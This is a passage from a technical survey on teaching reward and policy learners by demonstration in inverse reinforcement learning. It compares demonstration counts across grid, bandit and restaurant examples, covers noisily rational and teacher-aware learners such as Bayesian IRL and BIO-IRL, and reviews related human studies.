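The diamond game shows how much information about a task a transition model can contain. In the version by Bharti and colleagues, the right pick removes a diamond, any other pick leaves the board unchanged, and the game ends when the board is empty. The reward is -1 for a right pick and -2 for a wrong one, but the same negative reward for every pick would lead to the same behavior, since wrong picks only prolong the game. A reward learner that knows these transitions therefore has one weight to learn, the reward per pick. To teach it, the teacher can take the diamond on a board that has only one. If picks had a positive reward,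 the teacher would have kept choosing empty slots, so the weight must be negative.

One demonstration is enough here, compared with two for the linear policy learner, but only because the transition model already contains the rule about edges and ties. If every pick removed its diamond, all orders would clear the board equally fast, and a constant penalty couldn't express the rule.

Finally, a learner can reuse a reward when the environment changes. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that copying the behavior is enough to compare any two policies as long as the transitions and discount factor stay the same. The exact reward matters if they change. A learner that has the exact reward can compute a new policy without more demonstrations, as *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) points out. *An Algorithmic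 Perspective on Imitation Learning* gives the example of a four-legged robot, for which a reward for foot placement can carry over to new terrain, but a record of where the feet went is much harder to generalize.

### When a reward saves nothing

A reward learner loses its advantage over a policy learner if each state's options have their own features and nothing links one state to the next. Suppose a person eats at 20 restaurants with three dishes each, and no dish appears on two menus. Each meal is a separate one-step episode, and each of the 60 dishes has its own weight.

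If the person orders dish 1 at the first restaurant, the learner gets two constraints, w₁ ≥ w₂ and w₁ ≥ w₃. None of these weights appears in a constraint from another restaurant, so orders elsewhere can't imply either constraint. The learner has to see an order at all 20 restaurants, just as a learner that stores one choice per menu does. If the dishes shared features, such as price and spiciness, a few orders might be enough.

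A policy can take far fewer demonstrations than a reward if the person always orders the first dish on the menu. A policy learner with a single feature that equals 1 for the first dish and 0 for the others needs one demonstration, while a reward learner with a weight for every dish needs 20. The difference comes from the features, since a reward learner with the same single feature would also need one demonstration. When episodes last one step, teaching a reward and teaching a linear policy are the same problem.

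Walsh and Goschin describe a larger gap in favor of the policy. Their example is a bandit, a row of k slot machines, or "arms", whose payoffs vary at random around a different average for each arm. A teacher who wants the learner to know every average has to pull each arm many times. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the teacher tolerates an error of η in each average, and δ is the acceptable chance of failure, they put the total at

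k/(2η²) × ln(2k/δ) pulls.

With ten arms, an error of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, that is about 3,000 pulls. Teaching the best policy may take only one pull of the best arm, if the learner knows that there is only one best arm and that the teacher is showing it.

This learner sees payoffs, however, whereas a standard reward learner sees only choices. If each arm has its own weight, a reward learner can infer from one demonstration that the chosen arm is at least as good as each of the other nine. Those nine constraints fully define the behavioral equivalence class, so a reward learner that avoids ties needs only one pull too. The payoff learner's other 2,999 or so pulls provide information about values that don't affect which arm to choose. The bandit example therefore shows that learning the exact payoffs can take far more pulls than learning a policy, but it doesn't show that learning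 an equivalent reward does.

Walsh and Goschin still prefer to teach a model of the environment in large, structured problems, where a model usually has far fewer parameters than a policy.

### What the learner has to know

Bharti and colleagues argue that copying is the natural choice when a helpful teacher is available, because the learner needs only the demonstrations. A reward learner also needs access to the environment, or a model of it, to plan. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* finds copying easier, statistically and computationally, when the only goal is to imitate. Any solution to its reward-learning problem also solves the copying problem, but the reverse isn't true.

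A mistake in the transition model can cancel the saving in demonstrations. Suppose the learner wrongly believes that a wall separates the top right cell from the grey one. When the teacher goes down, the learner doesn't realize that the teacher has rejected a shortcut. From the full run, the learner can infer only that w₁ ≤ w₀ ≤ 0, so it may settle on the weights (−1, −2). It still goes around while it believes the wall is there. If its model is later corrected, it takes the shortcut and loses value, even though it has seen the most informative run in the grid. A lookup-table learner would keep going down, because it never relied on the model.

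Poor planning can hurt a learner as much as a wrong map. With the correct weights (−1, −4), a learner that looks only four moves ahead from the top right computes the same total, about −4.10, for reaching the terminal cell by the white route and for bumping into a wall four times. It has to look at least one move further to find that the costs stop after the terminal cell. A learner with the correct reward can therefore stay in the corner, while one that copied the teacher walks to the terminal cell.

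The features can also be wrong for the task. Only zero weights could explain the behavior of the earlier agent that set off on the detour and then turned up through the grey cell, but a lookup-table learner can copy that behavior from five pairs.

The table gives the number of demonstrations each learner needs in these examples. These numbers hold when the teacher's action is strictly best in every state and learners avoid weights that make actions tie. The last row is for the learner in the bandit example that sees payoffs and estimates all of them.

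| Learner | What it must know beforehand | n × n grid, two colors | Diamond game | 20 restaurants, no shared dishes | Ten-armed bandit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lookup-table policy | the states and actions | n² − 1 pairs | 15,624 boards | 20 | 1 |
| linear policy | features that can express the policy | at most 2 pairs, with feature counts as features | 2 boards | 20 with a weight per dish; 1 if "first on the menu" explains every order | 1 |
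| reward | reward features, transitions and discount factor, and how to plan | at most 2 complete runs | 1 board, with a flat charge per pick | 20 with a weight per dish | 1 |
| all payoffs | the range of the payoffs | – | – | – | about 3,000 |

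## What changes when the learner expects noisy demonstrations?

In the earlier sections, one demonstration could permanently rule out a reward, so a single mistake by the teacher could eliminate the true one. Many reward learners therefore assume a noisily rational demonstrator, who usually picks the best action and makes small mistakes more often than large ones. For these learners, a demonstration makes some rewards less likely without excluding any.

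### From constraints to probabilities

Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), introduced the Bayesian reward learner, which takes the probability of each action, P(a | s, w), to be proportional to exp(βQ*(s, a)). After the demonstrations, the learner's probability for each w, called the posterior, is proportional to its starting probability, or prior, times the likelihood of what it saw:

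P(w) × the product of P(a | s, w) over all demonstrated pairs.

Suppose there are two actions, and under some weights w the demonstrated one is worth g more than the other. The noisy model gives the demonstrated action a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−βg)), which rises smoothly with g. A hard constraint would instead keep w if g is at least zero and discard it otherwise. With β = 1, the probability is 0.73 for g = 1, 0.5 for a tie and 0.27 for g = −1.

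Repeating a demonstration now matters, because each showing multiplies the likelihood by another factor. Ramachandran and Amir assume that the teacher's choices are independent once the reward is fixed, so a second showing of the same choice counts as new evidence. Ten copies of one recording would therefore change the learner's posterior as much as ten separate decisions to make that choice.

Under this model, demonstrations can also count as evidence against the zero reward, which no set of hard constraints can exclude. With a zero reward, the teacher in the grid example would pick each of the four moves a quarter of the time, so the four-step run from the top right would have a probability of 1/256. Under the true weights (−1, −4) and β = 1, the probability is about 1/21. A learner that starts with even odds between the two is 99% sure of the true weights after seeing two such runs.

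The denominator that makes the action probabilities add up to 1 changes with w. Ramachandran and Amir write it as a constant and drop it in their proof that sampling is efficient, while Brown and Niekum use the full formula. Without the denominator, the learner favors any reward that makes the demonstrated actions valuable, even if the alternatives are more valuable still. Over the run from the top right, the action values add up to −12.1 under the true weights and 31.9 under (1, 0), weights that would keep an agent out of the terminal cell forever. With the denominator, the run's last step has a probability of about 1 in 10,000 under (1, 0), which makes those weights very unlikely.

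### How many demonstrations are enough?

If no reward function is ever ruled out completely, the teacher has to choose when to stop. It could stop when the acceptable rewards reach a chosen posterior probability, such as 95%, or when the learner's expected loss is small enough.

The simplest case has two actions and two possible rewards. Let β times the value gap between the actions be x under the true reward w* and −x under a rival w′, which prefers the other action by the same amount. When the teacher shows the better action,

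P(a | w*) / P(a | w′) = (1 + e^x) / (1 + e^(−x)) = e^x.

Each demonstration therefore adds exactly x to the log-odds, the logarithm of how many times more likely the true reward is than the rival. A probability of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, so a teacher starting from even odds must raise the log-odds from 0 to ln 19, or about 2.94. This takes 3 demonstrations if x = 1 and 30 if x = 0.1.

These figures assume that the teacher always shows the better action. A demonstrator who errs as often as the learner expects will sometimes subtract x instead of adding it. At x = 0.1, the demonstrator is wrong 47.5% of the time, and the learner needs about 600 demonstrations on average before correct choices outnumber errors by 30. The table compares the error-free and error-prone teachers for several gaps, with β = 1. The last column assumes an error-free teacher and a learner that draws its reward at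 random from the posterior.

| Value gap | 95%, error-free teacher | 95%, demonstrator who errs as expected (average) | Expected loss of 0.05 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6.5 | 3 |
| 0.25 | 12 | 96 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 30 | 600 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 295 | 59,000 | 0 |

For small gaps, making the gap ten times smaller takes ten times as many demonstrations from the error-free teacher, but a hundred times as many from the one who errs. Walsh and Goschin found the same quadratic growth when they extended the teaching dimension to noisy examples. In their noisy teaching dimension, the teacher chooses which examples to show but can't control how each one turns out. To teach a coin's probability of heads to within ε, with at most a chance δ of failure, the teacher needs

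ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

flips. That is 185 flips for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, and 738 if ε is halved. A learner flipping the coin alone would need just as many, because the teacher has nothing to choose except when to stop, and stopping early helps only if the learner knows it has a teacher. A teacher who demonstrates behavior is better off, since a deliberate teacher can decide what every demonstration shows.

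The last column of the table is very different from the others, with no gap taking more than six demonstrations under this stopping rule. A learner that adopts the wrong reward loses only the value gap, so the rewards that are hardest to tell apart also cause the least loss when confused. At a gap of 0.1, for example, choosing between the two rewards at random has an expected loss of only 0.05.

The number of demonstrations needed falls further if the learner averages over its uncertainty about the reward. Ramachandran and Amir prove that the policy with the lowest expected loss is the optimal policy for the posterior mean reward. In the two-reward example, one demonstration tips the mean toward the true reward, which is enough for this learner to pick the right action, however small x is.

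The learner's average direction can be correct while the learner is still very uncertain, though. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026) points out that a single half-space constraint aligned with the true weights makes the average direction exactly right. With three features, the remaining directions then fill half a sphere, and their average dot product with the true direction is only 0.5, where certainty would give 1. The paper therefore judges the learner by this average dot product.

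### Close calls are weak evidence

For a learner with hard constraints, the best demonstrations are often those in which the teacher barely prefers one action to another. These demonstrations define the boundaries of the behavioral equivalence class, and both SCOT and the volume method select them. A learner that expects noise, however, treats the action the teacher rejected as almost as likely as the one the teacher chose.

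Suppose the true weights in the grid are (−1, −2.6), so that the detour from the top right is barely better than the shortcut. A learner with hard constraints can exclude (−1, −2.5) after one demonstration of "down" in that cell. A noisy learner with β = 1 that starts with even odds between the two needs 74 demonstrations to reach 95% confidence in the true weights. If the true weights are (−1, −4) and the alternative is (−1, −2), the noisy learner needs five.

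The same close call can be good evidence against a reward that is far from the true one. With true weights of (−1, −2.6), three demonstrations of "down" are enough to reject (−1, −1), under which the detour would be a serious mistake. Only rewards just across the boundary take many repetitions to reject. If the learner expects noise, the teacher should therefore look for situations where the true reward and its main rivals disagree strongly, and use close calls only if small losses matter.

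A learner that expects noise can also learn from runs that would give a hard-constraint learner no further information. A hard-constraint learner can never rule out (−1, −2) using the run from the bottom right, because avoiding grey is the best choice there under both (−1, −2) and (−1, −4). But a noisily rational teacher who only mildly dislikes grey would sometimes stray into it. With β = 1, thirteen identical runs from the bottom right make the noisy learner 95% sure of (−1, −4) over (−1, −2), while four runs from the top right are enough.

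As β rises, each demonstration acts more like a hard constraint. For a value gap of 0.1 in the two-reward example, the teacher needs 30 demonstrations at β = 1, three at β = 10 and one at β = 30. In the limit, the learner makes the half-space assumption, although each repetition is still evidence against rewards under which the demonstrated action only ties for best.

### When a perfect teacher meets a learner that expects mistakes

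When a learner expects some errors but the teacher always shows the best action, the learner concludes that errors must greatly reduce the teacher's reward.

Doubling all the weights, for example, never changes the optimal behavior, but it makes mistakes rarer. A learner that expects noise can therefore tell the two scales apart, and perfect demonstrations make it favor the larger one. Starting from even odds between (−1, −4) and (−2, −8), it is almost 99% sure of the doubled weights after three runs from the top right. Between (−1, −4) and (−1, −40), it takes 19 runs to become 95% sure of the wrong one.

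Only the learner's prior limits this growth. For a single two-action choice and a normal prior for x with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the learner's most likely value of x is 0.4 after one perfect demonstration, 1.6 after ten, 3.4 after a hundred and 5.2 after a thousand.

Ramachandran and Amir suggest several priors, including a uniform one that limits the size of each reward. They also mention a flat prior with no limit, but it doesn't give a valid posterior when the demonstrations are perfect, because the likelihood doesn't fall as the rewards grow and so the total probability is infinite.

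A larger scale is harmless by itself, but it causes problems when one weight reaches the prior's limit before another. In the grid, suppose the true weights are (−1, −4), β = 1, and the prior is uniform with each weight between −4 and 4. The grey weight is already at its limit, but the white penalty can still grow, and a larger white penalty explains why the teacher never wastes a move.

If the teacher repeats the full run from the top right, the best-fitting weights are about (−1.58, −4), where the detour and the shortcut are exactly tied. More repetition only concentrates the posterior around that point, and about 32% of its probability stays on rewards that favor the shortcut. A learner with hard constraints can learn the whole class from seeing the same run once.

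Widening the limits to −8 and 8 fixes the problem here. The best-fitting weights are then about (−2.8, −8), which make the shortcut worse than the detour. Keeping the original limits and repeating only "down" in the top right cell also works, with a best fit near (−1.02, −4). The later steps of the run cause the error by raising the white penalty, although they are redundant as hard constraints.

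In *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, Lee and colleagues model human learners in a way that avoids this drift. They fix the length of w at 1 and treat every reward on the right side of a half-space constraint as equally likely to have produced the demonstration. On the wrong side, the likelihood falls exponentially with distance. A perfect demonstration therefore never makes an extreme reward more likely than a moderate one that also explains it.

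### Learners that see only averages

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply the noise to whole paths instead of single actions. If f is the sum of a path's features, then in an environment where actions have certain outcomes,

P(path | w) = exp(w · f) / Z(w),

where Z(w) makes the probabilities add up to 1. There is no separate β, because the length of w does the same job. The learner picks the weights that make the demonstrated paths most probable, and the slope of the log-likelihood, averaged over the demonstrations, is

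the demonstrations' average f − the model's average f.

At the best fit, the two averages are equal. The demonstrations enter the calculation only through their average, so the learner can't distinguish two teaching sets with the same average feature counts. Showing the whole set twice doesn't change what this learner infers, though it would change what a Bayesian learner infers. Repetition does matter if the learner penalizes large weights less as it gets more data, an option that Ziebart and colleagues also discuss.

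The teacher therefore has to match the average that the model produces under w*. By Carathéodory's theorem, any average of points in d dimensions is also a weighted average of at most d + 1 of those points. So d + 1 distinct paths are enough, provided the teacher can give them the right weights. The teacher sets these weights by repeating some paths more than others, so the total number of demonstrations can be much larger than d + 1.

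For example, suppose the learner considers only three paths from the top right cell of the grid, and the true weights are (−1, −4):

| Path | Discounted counts (white, grey) | Value | Share under the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| detour | (4.0951, 0) | −4.10 | 55% |
| detour after one wasted move | (4.6856, 0) | −4.69 | 30% |
| shortcut | (1.81, 0.9) | −5.41 | 15% |

A teacher who shows 11 detours, 6 detours with a wasted move and 3 shortcuts leads the learner to weights of about (−1.03, −4.05). These 20 demonstrations use three distinct paths, as the theorem allows for d = 2. Nine of them are mistakes, which the teacher has to include. If every demonstration is the detour, no finite weights match the average, and the learner's weights keep growing unless the learner penalizes large weights.

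How a learner interprets a demonstration depends on whether it assumes noise over whole paths or at each action. Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three equally good routes from A to B, two of which share their first road. The path model assigns each route a probability of one third. A model with noise at each action first splits the probability equally between the two roads out of A, so the route with its own first road gets one half and the two that share a road get one quarter each.

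They compared the two models on routes driven by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. The path model's most likely route covered 78.8% of the distance the drivers actually drove, compared with 77.3% for the action model. The advantage is small, but both models were predicting the same well-practiced drivers on the same roads, where most sensible models would do fairly well.

### Choosing examples for people

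In *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, Huang, Held and colleagues (2017) tested whether modeling an inexact learner helps in practice. The teacher is a simulated self-driving car, and the learner is a person who must infer how the car trades off safety against efficiency. The car chooses its demonstrations from 21,216 highway situations and always drives optimally for its reward.

A learner with hard constraints needed to see only one situation. Each rival reward under consideration led to at least a slightly different path there, so the car's exact path eliminated them all. But a person watching a car can't detect such slight differences.

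Huang and colleagues therefore built models of approximate learners that vary in two ways. A learner may eliminate a reward only when the best path under that reward is far enough from the one shown, or it may lower the reward's probability as the distance grows. The distance can be the difference in total reward, the physical distance between the paths, or whether they follow the same strategy, such as merging in front of another car. Lowering probabilities according to reward differences gives the maximum-entropy model, once the probabilities are normalized over paths. For each model, a greedy algorithm chose up to ten situations, each time adding the one that most increased the learner's probability of the true reward.

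In the user study, 161 people saw one of these sets of examples or the single example for an exact learner, then picked out the car's path in six new situations. The model that eliminates rewards using physical distance gave the best results, significantly better than the exact model's (p = 0.025). Most of the approximate models did little better than the exact one. Of these, the models based on reward differences, which include maximum entropy, did worst on average.

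This evidence is fairly weak, since Huang and colleagues picked the winning model from five and then tested it on the same participants' scores. The model's examples also didn't significantly beat eight randomly chosen ones (p = 0.23). The number of examples was almost uncorrelated with how well people did (r = 0.03), so the model's advantage didn't come just from showing more examples.

Coverage mattered more. People who had seen the car merge in front of others, but never behind them, tended to assume it always merged in front, and did worse than people who had seen no merging at all. None of the learner models predicts this mistake, and Huang and colleagues suggest people may partly copy behavior directly. After the researchers added examples so that every strategy appeared at least once, the set chosen using the best model did beat random examples (p = 0.049).

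*Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tested SCOT's demonstrations on people. Those who saw them answered 61% of test questions correctly, compared with 65% for people who saw moderately informative demonstrations and 67% for those who saw the least informative ones. The differences weren't statistically significant, with 54 participants in the three groups, but participants also rated SCOT's demonstrations as the least informative. The paper suggests that people may have needed redundant examples to reinforce what they had learned, which is consistent with close calls being weak evidence for a noisy learner.

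In a second experiment, however, people who saw five highly informative demonstrations got 46% of the hardest questions right, compared with 34% for people whose five demonstrations worked up from easy ones. This may be because close calls are most useful for predicting other close calls.

When a learner expects noisy demonstrations, the teacher also has a reason to repeat a step within a single demonstration. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2026; first published in 2016) models a teacher who chooses the path that best convinces a noisily rational observer. When extra steps carry little penalty, the model predicts that the teacher will loop back to repeat an informative move. The researchers asked people to show a partner which colored tiles were safe, and some looped back and forth between safe tiles of different colors. People who were just doing the task took efficient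 routes. A standard maximum likelihood learner learned the reward better from the people who were showing it. Each loop after the first would be redundant to a learner with hard constraints.

### Demonstrators who really make mistakes

A demonstrator's mistakes can reveal how much better one option is than another. If someone whose β is known picks one of two options 73% of the time, the options differ in value by ln(0.73/0.27)/β, or about 1/β. If they always picked the better option, the learner could tell only which one it was.

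Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, prove a version of this for demonstrators who are still learning. If the observer knows only that the demonstrator's average shortfall per step eventually goes to zero, it can learn which action is best by copying the demonstrator's latest choice, but no method can guarantee that it will learn the sizes of the rewards. If the demonstrator settles into noisily rational behavior with a known β, the observer can recover the sizes from how often the demonstrator takes each action, once it fixes an arbitrary constant such as the sum of the rewards.

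This advantage depends on having the right model of the mistakes. Kim and colleagues avoid modeling them. They limit how far each demonstrator's behavior can fall short of the best possible, and keep every reward under which it stays within that limit. In the grid, if the white weight is fixed at −1 and the demonstrator takes the detour but may be up to 0.2 below the best value, the grey weight must be at most −2.317. For a perfect demonstrator, it must be at most −2.539.

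These are still hard constraints, so repeating a demonstration adds no information, though a new demonstrator can shrink the set of possible rewards further. A declared limit that is too small can permanently exclude the true reward, and if the limit is too large, the demonstrations provide little information.

Kim and colleagues also construct cases where a maximum-entropy learner keeps a fixed error even though a mixture of the demonstrators comes arbitrarily close to optimal behavior. Maximum likelihood tends to assign high rewards to whatever the demonstrators do often, including their shared mistakes, and more demonstrations of the same kind don't correct this.

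*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) keeps the noisy model but separates the noise into two parts for robot tasks. One parameter controls how reliably the demonstrator picks a good plan, and another controls how precisely they carry it out. A learner can then attribute a clumsy grasp to poor execution rather than a different goal.

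## Does it help if the learner knows the examples were chosen?

A learner that knows its teacher picks informative examples can also learn from what the teacher left out. Suppose the teacher in the grid shows only the run from the bottom right, which stays on white cells. An ordinary reward learner can infer that w₁ ≤ w₀ ≤ 0, but not whether to take the shortcut from the top right. A single run from the top right would have been enough to teach the detour, so a learner that knows the teacher picks informative examples can infer from the absence of that run that the shortcut is better.

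Reasoning about the teacher's choice saves a demonstration here. The rewards that favor the shortcut but otherwise avoid grey satisfy 2.539w₀ ≤ w₁ ≤ w₀. An ordinary learner needs two demonstrations to learn both inequalities, one from the top right and one from the bottom middle or bottom right. A learner that reasons about the teacher's choice needs only the bottom one.

The saving can be much larger. Walsh and Goschin discuss rules that accept an item only if it has every property on some list. To teach a list of ten properties, the teacher normally shows one acceptable item with exactly those ten, then ten unacceptable items that each lack one of them. If the learner knows that the teacher chooses examples well, the acceptable item alone is enough, because the teacher would have left out any property that didn't matter.

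Children seem to reason this way too. Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011), in *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy*, gave 85 preschoolers a toy with four hidden functions. When an adult taught them one function, the children found an average of 0.72 of the other three. They found 1.2 when the adult seemed to discover the function by accident, and 1.3 when the adult taught it but broke off to do something else. The children who saw a complete lesson apparently concluded, wrongly, that there was little else to find.

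### A reward learner that expects a teacher

Brown and Niekum built this inference into a reward learner called BIO-IRL, for Bayesian Information-Optimal Inverse Reinforcement Learning. It multiplies the ordinary Bayesian learner's likelihood by a term for how informative the demonstrations look:

P(D | w) ∝ exp(−λ × infoGap(D, w)) × the product of P(a | s, w) over all pairs in D.

To compute the gap for candidate weights w and a set D of m runs, the learner plans with w, works out which runs SCOT would choose to teach the resulting policy, and keeps the first m. It then scores D and the SCOT runs by how closely each set's constraint vectors match the ones that define the policy's behavioral equivalence class. The gap is the absolute difference between the two scores.

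To compute the score, the learner pairs each demonstrated vector with the closest unused vector from the class. Each pair contributes 1 − θ/180, where θ is the angle between its vectors in degrees, and the score is the sum of these contributions divided by the number of vectors in the class. The parameter λ sets how strongly the learner assumes the demonstrations are informative, and λ = 0 gives the ordinary Bayesian learner.

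Here is the calculation for the run from the bottom right, after dropping redundant constraints:

| Candidate weights | Score of the run shown | Score of SCOT's first run | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −4), detour | 0.935 | 1 | 0.065 |
| (−1, −2), shortcut | 0.940 | 0.940 | 0 |

The demonstrated actions are optimal under both candidates, so an ordinary learner with a large β that starts with even odds keeps them. BIO-IRL favors the shortcut by 1.07 to 1 if λ = 1, by 1.9 to 1 if λ = 10 and by about 685 to 1 if λ = 100. The two candidates' scores differ only slightly because a demonstrated vector gets most of a point for being near the right one, so λ has to be large to have much effect.

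How much the learner infers can depend on an arbitrary tie-break in SCOT's code. When teaching the shortcut, SCOT could start with the run from the top right, bottom middle or bottom right, since each covers one of the two constraints. The table is based on a start from the bottom right. If the learner's copy of SCOT picks the top right instead, the gap for (−1, −2) rises to 0.049, and the odds at λ = 100 fall from 685:1 to about 5:1.

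Brown and Niekum first tried BIO-IRL on a chain of states with three features (orange, white and black) and two actions in each state. A single demonstrated run was consistent with several policies. The ordinary learner gave a likelihood of 1 to every reward that produced any of these policies, because the likelihood depended only on whether the run was optimal under that reward.

BIO-IRL gave the highest likelihood to rewards that make orange and black equally good and both better than white. If black were better than both of the others, an informative teacher would have started in the leftmost state and moved right to the end. The demonstrated run did not do that, so BIO-IRL lowered the likelihood of such rewards. But it can't distinguish between rewards that lead to the same policy, because the gap depends only on the policy.

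### The ball-sorting test

The larger test simulated moving balls into four bins at the corners of a table. Brown and Niekum divided the table into a 6×6 grid, which gave 36 starting positions according to their appendix (the main text says 25). The reward had five features, one for each bin and one for the table, so the best bin for a ball depended on the bins' rewards and their distances from the ball.

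The researchers drew 50 random rewards, chose demonstrations for each with SCOT, and gave them one at a time to BIO-IRL and to the ordinary Bayesian learner. Both learners used β = 100, and BIO-IRL used λ = 100. After each demonstration, they measured how often the policy for the learner's most likely reward chose a wrong action, and how much value that policy lost. BIO-IRL learned more efficiently from the same demonstrations.

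This experiment was close to the best case for BIO-IRL. When BIO-IRL evaluates the true reward, it runs SCOT and gets back the demonstrations it was given, provided both runs break ties the same way. The gap is then zero, so even a large λ doesn't penalize the true reward. The experiment shows that the extra term can help when its assumption is true. Brown and Niekum did not test BIO-IRL on randomly chosen demonstrations or on demonstrations from people.

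*Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) applies a similar idea to learners that adjust their parameters a little after each example. In each round the teacher picks one example from a random batch. The learner looks for parameters that explain both the example and why the teacher preferred it to the rest of the batch. Yuan and colleagues prove that this speeds up learning under mild assumptions, and found gains in several tasks, including inverse reinforcement learning. The learner has to know what else was in the batch, just as BIO-IRL has to know which other runs the teacher could have shown.

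### How much stopping early can save

The coin problem illustrates how large the gain can be. An ordinary learner needs 185 flips to learn the probability of heads to within ε = 0.1. Walsh and Goschin consider a learner whose teacher can see the flips, knows the true probability, and may stop at any time. The learner knows these facts about the teacher, but not the probability itself.

The teacher stops as soon as the observed share of heads is within ε/2 of the truth. The learner then picks a value within ε/2 of the observed share, so its error is at most ε. In the worst case the teacher still needs all 185 flips, but it can usually stop much sooner.

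With a fair coin, the first two flips show one head and one tail half the time, and the teacher can then stop. On average, the teacher needs about 13 flips. For ε = 0.05, the average is about 25, while the ordinary learner needs 738.

A short argument shows why the average number of flips grows like 1/ε instead of 1/ε². After the first flip, one side leads by one. Because the coin is fair, the expected lead of that side stays at one until the teacher stops. The teacher stops after n flips if the lead is at most εn, so on average εn is a little over one, and n is a little over 1/ε. Using a continuous approximation, Walsh and Goschin prove that the average is at most on the order of 1/ε for normally distributed outcomes. Their simulations of coins show the same growth.

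The learner can even reach the opposite conclusion from what the flips alone suggest. Suppose it only has to learn which side the coin favors, and it sees the flips in order. After a first flip of heads, the teacher stops if the coin favors heads and flips exactly once more if it favors tails. A learner that knows this rule therefore concludes from two heads in a row that the coin favors tails.

BIO-IRL doesn't use the teacher's decision to stop as evidence, because it compares the m runs it has received with SCOT's first m runs.

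### A model of the teacher

In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho and colleagues model a teacher who assumes that the observer is an ordinary Bayesian learner, which expects a noisily rational demonstrator who is just doing the task. Write P_observing(w | run) for the probability that this observer gives to w after seeing a run. A person who is showing the task favors runs that would lead the observer to the true reward:

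P_showing(run | w) ∝ P_observing(w | run)^α.

With α = 0 the teacher picks runs at random, and as α grows it concentrates on the most convincing ones.

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives the example of a robot that knows walking on pavement is allowed and has to learn whether walking on grass is too. If grass is allowed, a person who is just doing the task is equally likely to take either route. If it isn't, they take the pavement. An observer who starts from even odds and sees the person take the pavement puts the chance that grass is allowed at one third. An observer who sees them take the grass is certain that it is allowed.

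A teacher who wants to convey that grass is allowed should therefore walk on it. The learner can use the same reasoning when it sees someone take the pavement:

| Demonstrator | Chance of taking the grass, if allowed | Learner's probability that grass is allowed, after seeing pavement |
|---|---|---|
| just doing the task | 50% | 33% |
| showing, α = 1 | 75% | 20% |
| showing, α = 2 | 90% | 9% |
| showing, very large α | near 100% | near 0% |

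Each row assumes that the learner knows which kind of demonstrator it is watching.

Ho and colleagues tested the model by asking 59 people to move to one of three goals in a small grid. For the two goals where the model predicted a difference, people asked to show a partner the goal's location took the more revealing path in about 1.8 of every 3 trials, compared with about 1.1 for people who were just doing the task.

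In *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018) then showed new participants 464 demonstrations from their earlier experiment on safe and dangerous tile colors. Half of the demonstrations had been made to teach, and these multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.5. Telling participants that the demonstrator was trying to teach multiplied the odds by only 1.14.

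The smaller effect may come from observers paying more attention when they expected a lesson, rather than from the extra inference. If the inference were responsible, being told that a demonstration was chosen to teach should help most when that was true, and could hurt otherwise. The researchers found no significant interaction between what observers were told and how the demonstrations were made.

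### When nobody chose the demonstrations to teach

If nobody chose the demonstration deliberately, the extra inference can mislead the learner. Suppose the true weights in the grid are (−1, −4), and the run from the bottom right is a recording of someone who happened to start there. An ordinary learner has no reason to prefer (−1, −2), but BIO-IRL with λ = 100 favors those weights by 685 to 1, so it takes the shortcut from the top right and loses 1.31. A run from the top right would correct the mistake, because the action term would then count overwhelmingly against (−1, −2). With λ = 1 the learner would barely have been misled, but it would also gain little when a teacher did choose the demonstration.

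Milli and Dragan prove that wrongly assuming a teacher is at least as bad as wrongly assuming there isn't one. Let U be the payoff that the person and the learner share, such as the accuracy of the learner's answer. Call a learner "aware" if it assumes that it has a teacher. Then

U(teacher, aware) ≥ U(teacher, ordinary) ≥ U(doer, ordinary) ≥ U(doer, aware).

The first inequality holds because the aware learner responds optimally to a teacher. The second holds because teaching an ordinary learner works at least as well as just doing the task. The third holds because the ordinary learner responds optimally to someone just doing the task.

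They also tested both learners on the human demonstrations from Ho and colleagues' experiment with colored tiles. The aware learner did slightly worse than the ordinary one even when people were trying to teach, although the difference wasn't significant. In simulations where the teacher followed the model exactly, the aware learner did better, so the problem was that real people didn't behave as the model assumed.

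Part of the difference arose because not everyone asked to teach did so; the teaching model was the better fit for only 70% of them. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mixture, the aware learner's accuracy fell to 90% and the ordinary learner's hardly changed. The aware learner was still ahead, so people must also have departed from the teaching model in other ways. Giving the aware learner a model that predicted people's actions better did not improve its accuracy.

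Results are better when researchers design both the teacher and the learner. In *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022) trained simulated robots to arrange three blocks. Suppose the goal is to put the blue block next to the green one, which is already near the red one. Moving the blue block leaves it unclear whether it belongs next to green or red, so a good teacher moves the green block to the blue one instead. The researchers rewarded both the teacher and the learner for making their own goals easy to recognize. With both rewards in place, the learner learned faster and misread fewer goals than with standard demonstrations, especially when there were few demonstrations.

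Even cooperative agents can misunderstand each other. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) points out that the same situation can have more than one stable pairing of actions and interpretations, so a person and a robot may settle on different ones. Walsh and Goschin also note that if the teacher uses an approximation to choose examples, the learner has to know which one. SCOT's tie in the grid is a small example of this problem.

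The teacher also needs an accurate idea of what the learner already knows. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* simulated four teachers who took turns without seeing one another's lessons. They lost part of the advantage of choosing examples because they repeated what the learner had already learned. A learner that treated each repeated example as a deliberate choice could draw the wrong conclusion from it.

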